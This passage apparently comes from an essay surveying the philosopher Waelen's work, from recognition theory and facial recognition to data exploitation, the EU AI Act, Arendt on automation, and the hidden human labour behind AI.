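Honneth and Taylor wrote about relations between people, so it is unclear whether software can misrecognise anyone. Waelen answers with a distinction from the philosopher Arto Laitinen. On one account, recognition is mutual, and people can receive it only from someone they consider capable of giving it. A person who considers a machine capable of recognition could therefore feel misrecognised by it, and Waelen thinks this is more likely in cultures that personify AI.

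On the other account, recognition is adequate regard, an attitude that one party has towards another, who may not know about it. Waelen sets aside whether a machine can have attitudes and looks at its effect on people. If a system harms people's self-worth as another person's contempt would, it makes sense to say that it misrecognises them. Whether a system does this is an empirical question, and she cites no study that answers it.

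This pragmatic answer leaves out the attitude that the definition requires. If only effects matter, an unflattering mirror could misrecognise people too. Waelen's discussion of misidentification suggests a better answer. When police forces keep using a system that works badly on Black faces, the people who made that decision show a lack of respect, whatever the software can or can't do. A later paper, *Towards (Unilateral) Recognition of "the Technological Other"*, extends adequate regard in the opposite direction, to technology as something people might recognise.

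### Honneth's problem with power

Honneth's theory has a weakness that matters especially for a thesis about power. Rutherford (2026), in *Honneth's dialectical shortcoming*, argues that Honneth sees recognition as always increasing freedom and neglects the power relations that can turn it into a tool of domination. Critics call recognition that serves domination ideological recognition. For example, a company might praise its staff for their devotion so that they accept unpaid overtime. The staff do receive esteem, but it helps keep them in a bad position. Rutherford thinks Honneth's criteria can't reliably identify such cases, because Honneth pays too little attention to how social systems shape how people treat each other.

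Waelen's framework answers part of this objection. A reviewer who asks about systemic power would notice who gains from the praise, and one who asks about constitutive power would notice how it shapes the staff's idea of themselves. But Waelen doesn't ask these questions about recognition itself in chapter 7, which makes greater accuracy look like the solution to misidentification. A system that identified everyone equally well would give the police more power over everyone, a danger she does cover in chapter 5, under anonymity and excessive law enforcement. Similarly, the clothes shop could describe its customers better by collecting more data about them, but they would then have less control over that data.

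The framework still has trouble with people who embrace the role that others praise them for. Devoted employees, for example, may believe they are following their own judgement and living the life they want. To call them unfree, Waelen would need a way to distinguish their own judgement from one that the praise has produced, and her definition of autonomy doesn't provide one.

### Data and exploitation

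In chapter 8 Waelen asks whether datafication, the conversion of people's behaviour into data, is exploitation. Zuboff often says that surveillance capitalism exploits people but never defines exploitation. Karl Marx used the term for a specific injustice, in which workers have to accept wage labour because they don't own the means of production, and capitalists keep the surplus value of what the workers make.

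Christian Fuchs applies this directly to social media, arguing that users are unpaid workers because they create the data that platforms sell. Nikhil Venkatesh draws a looser comparison. He argues that users resemble producers more than consumers, because an online profile expresses a person's inner life, as Marx thought work did, and people need social contact as workers need an income.

Waelen rejects both arguments because she considers users passive. She argues that platforms sell predictions of behaviour, which they produce themselves by analysing data, and that the data is only a by-product of people's searches and conversations. Her point about predictions is not decisive, because a cotton picker doesn't make the shirt either and Marx would still call the picker exploited. Her point about by-products is stronger, since someone who writes to a friend isn't working.

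Waelen's own argument keeps Venkatesh's ideas about self-expression and social need and adds the philosopher Hallie Liberto's account of exploitation. For Liberto, people can be wrongfully exploited even when they have reasonable alternatives, if all the alternatives carry unjust burdens. They then face a double bind, a choice between two bad options. People can refuse cookies, pay in cash and ask their friends to change messaging apps, but this makes it harder to take part in social life, so they must compromise either the ownership of their data or their social needs. Waelen treats this ownership as a moral right because the data expresses who someone is, and she doesn't conclude that users are owed a share of the profits.

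Computer vision requires a broader version of the argument. Amazon Go shops, which use cameras and other sensors to charge customers without a checkout, don't serve an obvious social need. Waelen therefore restates the second option as no longer participating in modern life. She says the dilemma will apply once such systems are a normal part of society.

Waelen writes that datafication is appropriation and not a transaction, because companies take data without meaningful consent. This is in tension with the definition of exploitation that she attributes to most theorists, which is taking advantage of someone in an exchange, and with the idea of a double bind, which requires that the person has some choice, however bad. Facebook users have such a choice, but a passer-by in view of a street camera does not, so "appropriation" describes the passer-by's case better than "exploitation".

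### Limits, the AI Act and the public columns

The thesis is purely conceptual, so Waelen calls its implications "hypothetical" and explains that real effects depend on the application, its setting and the people involved. She also argues that a brief loss of anonymity may matter little, but that such losses add up once a technology is everywhere. This is plausible, though the total effect depends on how widely people adopt the technology and how they respond to it. In the final chapter, she acknowledges that her approach considers only effects on humans and that she focused on applications that analyse people. She recommends case studies as a next step.

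Waelen discusses the 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act and points out that its ban on real-time remote identification in public places would still allow facial recognition on stored footage, at close range or in private spaces. The act became law in 2024 and its prohibitions took effect in February 2025, but an amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026).

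Between May and August 2023, Waelen also presented her research to a wider public in columns for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The June column, *Computer Vision's implications for human autonomy* (2023), covers privacy, identity and human agency, and Waelen says in it that further columns will cover social control and sustainability. It discusses benefits more than chapter 5 of the thesis does. Waelen uses travellers who depend on photo translation apps to illustrate the loss of skills in the thesis, but in the column she cites Google Lens, which translates foreign text, as a way for people to understand their surroundings better.

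## Research at Bonn on AI, work and the human condition (2023 to 2026)

Waelen joined the Sustainable AI Lab at the University of Bonn in 2023. The post brought her close to a problem she had left open, since sustainability was the principle that had fitted worst into her account of power. The lab is part of the university's Institute for Science and Ethics, and Aimee van Wynsberghe, an ethicist of technology, founded it in November 2021. The lab says on its conference website that it was founded because researchers had published a great deal on using AI for sustainable development but little on the carbon emissions, mining and electronic waste that AI itself causes.

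Van Wynsberghe divides sustainable AI into two branches. AI for sustainability uses the technology for sustainable ends, such as monitoring crops with computer vision so that farmers waste less of the harvest. The sustainability of AI concerns how the systems themselves are made and run, including the data centre that the crop monitoring depends on. The Sustainable AI Lab studies both, and its research questions include how to measure AI's environmental harm and why sustainability is a value.

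The University of Bonn's CV for Waelen, dated March 2025, lists her as a researcher at the lab and mentions a visit to Macquarie University's philosophy department in Sydney that April. Her 2026 essay on existentialism still gives Bonn as her affiliation.

### Waste, emotions and imagination

In February 2024 Waelen and Tijs Vandemeulebroucke published an opinion piece in the Belgian magazine *Knack* on the material downside of AI and the lack of attention to sustainability. She had already written about the waste from menstrual products in the Dutch newspaper *NRC* in December 2022, while still at Twente. With Larissa Bolte, she also wrote a chapter on AI, critical theory and the concept of progress, a natural topic for someone who practises immanent critique. Bolte and van Wynsberghe have described a "structural turn" in AI ethics.

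Waelen continued her work on computer vision in another 2024 article. Emotion recognition systems infer what people feel from their faces, body language or tone of voice. Their designers must make assumptions about what emotions are, how they show and what they are worth, and Waelen used the philosophy of emotions to challenge those assumptions. In her thesis she had examined what a smile-checking camera does to waiters, and the newer article raises the prior question of whether such a camera could correctly identify what a waiter feels.

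*How Much of Our Humanity Are We Willing to Outsource to AI?* (Cammers-Goodwin and Waelen, 2024) was written for the American magazine *The Nation* in response to Sora, an OpenAI system, not yet public at the time, that makes videos from written prompts. Waelen's co-author, Sage Cammers-Goodwin, is a philosopher of technology at Twente. They are glad that AI ethics is getting attention but think this attention distracts from the deeper question of whether people should welcome AI at all. People who ask only how to regulate and improve AI, they argue, take its arrival for granted.

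Cammers-Goodwin and Waelen distinguish creating, which means turning a vision into a painting or a film, from imagining, which means having the vision. A prompt leaves most of a scene open and Sora fills in the details, so they credit Sora with imagination. They fear that people will lose skills, as happened with mental arithmetic and map reading, and that the abilities that set humans apart will no longer be needed.

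The fear about skills is the better founded of the two. An ability can matter to the person who has it even if a machine has it too. Chess players, for example, have been losing to computers since the 1990s and still play. But a machine can certainly reduce the price of an ability. The essay gives the example of the film producer Tyler Perry, who halted an $800 million studio expansion after seeing what Sora could do. The immediate loss for the people who would have built the sets is a job.

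### Labour, work and action

In *The desirability of automizing labor* (2025), an overview published in *Philosophy Compass*, Waelen separates two philosophical debates about replacing workers with AI or robots. One is about distributive justice, or who should get what if technology makes unemployment permanent. The other is about how a job relates to a meaningful life. The distinction is useful because a basic income could pay a laid-off worker's rent without replacing whatever the work meant to them. Waelen also suggests that researchers study the environmental side of automation.

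She developed the second debate, and some of the environmental suggestion, in *Rethinking automation and the future of work with Hannah Arendt* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. Arendt, a German-American political thinker, distinguished three activities in her 1958 book *The Human Condition*:

- Labour meets the needs of survival. People cook a meal, eat it and soon have to cook again.
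- Work produces lasting things, such as tables and buildings, which outlive their makers and form a world that people share.
- Action is what people do and say among others who are all different from them. Through it they can begin something new, as in politics.

In antiquity, slaves did the labour inside the household, out of public view. Arendt thought that in modern societies labour had become the central human activity, and the labouring animal had replaced the maker of things. *Burnout as breakdown of one's existence in the world* traces her account of this change and applies the same book to exhaustion.

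Waelen first claims that this diagnosis still holds and that labour and consumption still dominate society. She uses the more recent notion of immaterial labour to include the many people who now produce information, services or moods rather than working in factories.

She also claims that debates about automation would benefit from Arendt's distinction between labour and work, since people tend to use the two words interchangeably. Someone who welcomes the end of work may mean only the end of drudgery.

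The third claim builds on Arendt's warning about a society of labourers without labour, in which automation could free people who no longer know the "higher and more meaningful activities" that would make the freedom worth having. Waelen infers that they may fill their time with consumption, and so adds over-consumption to the problems that automation causes. This also connects the article with the lab's theme, because making the things people buy to pass the time takes energy and materials.

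Waelen argues that Arendt's description of the human condition can clarify what people fear when they say that automation threatens meaning. She concludes that societies can counter the threats by valuing work and action more highly.

The advice suits a world in which machines take over labour and leave work and action to people. But Sora automates filmmaking, which is work in Arendt's sense, and the automation of this kind of making alarmed Waelen in *The Nation*. Action is safer because it consists in people appearing before one another, which a machine can't do for them. Revaluing work or action also doesn't resolve the question of income raised in the overview. Arendt's ranking has another drawback, since caring for a child or a sick parent counts largely as labour, though many people find it more meaningful than making tables.

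### The labour inside AI

Waelen's next paper, *Considering the Social and Economic Sustainability of AI* (Waelen and van Wynsberghe, 2025), came out in July 2025. It is partly about how much human labour AI requires, although talk of automation makes it sound as if AI does away with that labour. Waelen and van Wynsberghe start from the common view that sustainability has an environmental, a social and an economic pillar. They argue that research on sustainable AI has dealt almost entirely with the environment. They include van Wynsberghe's own papers in this criticism, because her definition of sustainable AI named social justice alongside ecological integrity, but she then discussed only environmental impact.

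They argue that the three kinds of cost depend on one another. Miners who dig up lithium, copper or gold for AI hardware risk accidents and exposure to toxins, and the mines can contaminate nearby drinking water. Chip production can deplete the water supply, which also harms local farmers, so the same shortage is an environmental, social and economic cost.

The link to sustainability is looser for data workers, who label images, filter data or give feedback on a chatbot's answers. Some work for outsourcing companies, usually on short contracts, while others pick up single tasks on online platforms and have no employer. Their pay is often low and the law protects them poorly, and even a platform that ran entirely on solar power could treat them this badly. They still fall under sustainability because the concept covers a product's whole life cycle, and people work at every stage of it, down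 to the processing of electronic waste.

A definition this wide covers much of what people already call justice, and its pillars can conflict. If a polluting mine closes, the water is protected but the miners lose their wages. Waelen and van Wynsberghe recognise part of this difficulty. They grant that platform work is an opportunity for people whom the ordinary labour market excludes, such as women with care duties or migrants still learning the language, but reply that this doesn't excuse exploitation. They don't say how to decide when the same village would experience both the environmental gain and the economic loss.

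Waelen and van Wynsberghe also extend an earlier paper in which van Wynsberghe and a colleague named Stone argued that AI needs repair, meaning both its physical infrastructure and the popular picture of it as something that floats in a cloud. Waelen and van Wynsberghe want to repair the picture of AI as automatic too, and to change the labour market behind it so that it pays and protects workers better. They repeat the complaint from *The Nation* about inevitability but call it reification, which means presenting something that people chose as if it were simply given. In their view, the AI industry rests on a Western, profit-driven ideology that reification hides.

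The paper also criticizes ethicists. It describes privacy, transparency and trustworthiness as concerns that apply mostly to Western societies and to AI's users, a minority of the world's population. This seems hasty in the case of transparency. People who label data through a platform may not know which company wants the labels or why, and a right to be told would help them at least as much as it helps users of the finished product.

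### Horkheimer's skyscraper

In 2025 Waelen also reviewed two related books, Simon Lindgren's critical theory of AI and *Feeding the Machine*, in which James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant describe the hidden workers behind AI. In 2026 she published a critique of AI labour in the journal *Constellations* with Jean-Philippe Deranty, a philosopher at Macquarie who has written extensively on work and on Honneth.

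Waelen and Deranty (2026) begin *Making AI work* with an image from Max Horkheimer, who around 1930 described society as a skyscraper. Capitalists live at the top, with big landowners and the holders of powerful jobs just beneath them. Professors and engineers come next, then craftsmen, grocers and farmers, and near the bottom the unskilled, the unemployed, the old and the sick. The exploited people of poorer countries are below them all, in "the actual foundation of misery". The basement is a slaughterhouse, while people on the upper floors have a fine view of the stars. Horkheimer thought that those people would grow dizzy if they looked down, and Waelen and Deranty want their readers to have the same reaction.

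They do this by mapping all the human labour that AI needs, from the mines and factories that supply the hardware, through the collection and labelling of data, to the researchers and engineers who develop the models. Most earlier research came from law, sociology and economic geography, and few scholars had covered the whole chain. Waelen and Deranty also found little philosophy in it. Many researchers had called particular jobs precarious or exploitative, but it takes an ethical argument to show when a job fits those descriptions and why that makes it unjust.

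The harms fall into three groups. One is precarious conditions, which include insecure contracts, low pay, and dangers to health from working in mines or from the disturbing material that some data workers have to look at.

A second group concerns how hidden AI work is. The public rarely sees AI workers, partly because many work at home and companies present their products as automatic. Workers themselves may not know what their task contributes to, and they seldom meet people at other stages of the chain, which makes it harder to organise.

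The remaining harms come from unequal power. Companies can pit workers in different places against each other, and much of the worst-paid labour is done in former Western colonies. Waelen and Deranty see the industry's relation to these countries as a continuation of older patterns of domination.

They explain why all this is unjust using Honneth's theory, which Waelen had applied to facial recognition in her thesis, and in particular his idea that people need esteem for what they contribute to society. Every type of labour on the map is necessary for AI to exist, yet only a few of the workers, mostly those who develop the models, receive good pay and public credit. The rest suffer misrecognition "as workers and inhabitants of the majority world", the countries where most people live.

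Waelen and Deranty's argument requires only that people whose labour is indispensable get so little that they can't live securely or take pride in what they do, and this is true of many data workers and miners. It doesn't require equal acclaim, which necessity alone couldn't justify. An office also needs its electrician, but nobody concludes that the electrician deserves the same acclaim as the architect.

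They concede that Honneth isn't the most obvious choice. They could have built on the concepts of exploitation or alienation, or on the first Frankfurt School generation's critique of capitalism, and they call their subtitle, "a critical theory of AI production", humble for that reason. Waelen had used the concept of exploitation in her thesis to criticise data harvesting. They prefer recognition here because the harms are varied and have social, cultural and geopolitical causes as well as economic ones. Honneth's theory also starts from people's experience of injustice.

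The choice works well for hiddenness. Suppose a company paid its content moderators well but forbade them to say what they did. It would be hard to call them exploited, but they would still get no credit for a job that others depend on. Alienation also explains part of the problem, though. Karl Marx used the word for workers cut off from the product of their own labour, which describes someone who draws boxes around pedestrians in images all day without knowing who is building the car.

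Recognition is less convincing as an explanation of low pay. Rutherford's objection that Honneth neglects social systems applies here, and on a labelling platform the relevant system is competition. A client who sincerely admired the workers might still choose the cheapest bid because rival firms do. Waelen and Deranty include these economic pressures in their account of the harms. But if the pressures produce the low pay, greater esteem won't raise it unless someone also changes the market, for example through unions or minimum rates.

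The paper is also in tension with the Arendt article. Labelling images is clearly labour in Arendt's sense, because it is endlessly repeated and leaves the worker with nothing to show for it. Arendt's ranking suggests freeing people from such tasks, while Honneth's theory suggests honouring those who do them. A society could try both by paying labellers properly while it automates the task. The labellers would then need somewhere else to earn recognition, and neither paper settles where that would be.

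### Advice for users

In the essay *Existentialists wanted*, published in *Philosophy & Technology*, Waelen (2026) complains that the wider research community takes philosophy of AI seriously only when it serves ethics. Philosophers therefore write recommendations for policymakers and developers, and few advise ordinary users on how to live. Yet AI is changing how people relate to their loved ones, their colleagues and their own abilities. Waelen thinks this alters what it means and feels like to be human, and she calls for an existentialist philosophy of AI to help people make sense of it.

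Existentialists such as Jean-Paul Sartre and Albert Camus wrote about how to live when nothing outside a person fixes the meaning of their life. Some philosophers had already applied their ideas to AI. *An absurdist ethics of AI*, for example, starts from Camus's idea of the absurd, the clash between people's longing for a complete explanation and a world that doesn't supply one. As its title shows, the paper still treats the subject as ethics, a habit Waelen wants philosophers to break.

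Much of the essay extends what she had argued before. Two prominent topics in her thesis, self-development and the effect of cameras on people's idea of themselves, are existential themes, though she did not call them that. Cammers-Goodwin and Waelen had also said in 2024 that ethics was crowding out the question of what it means to be human. They raised that question to challenge whether society should have such systems at all, whereas the 2026 essay is written for people who already live with AI everywhere and need guidance in that "new reality".

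This revises the programme's aim, or at least adds something the earlier framework didn't provide for. A critical theorist wants to change society, while an existentialist can help someone whose circumstances won't change soon. That help is useful, but it may also make the circumstances easier to put up with. Members of the Frankfurt School raised this objection. Herbert Marcuse criticised Sartre for locating freedom in the individual's consciousness whatever the social conditions, and Theodor Adorno attacked the German existentialists' talk of authenticity. An office worker whose employer requires an AI assistant can decide what attitude to take to it, and perhaps which skills to keep practising at home, but not whether to use it.
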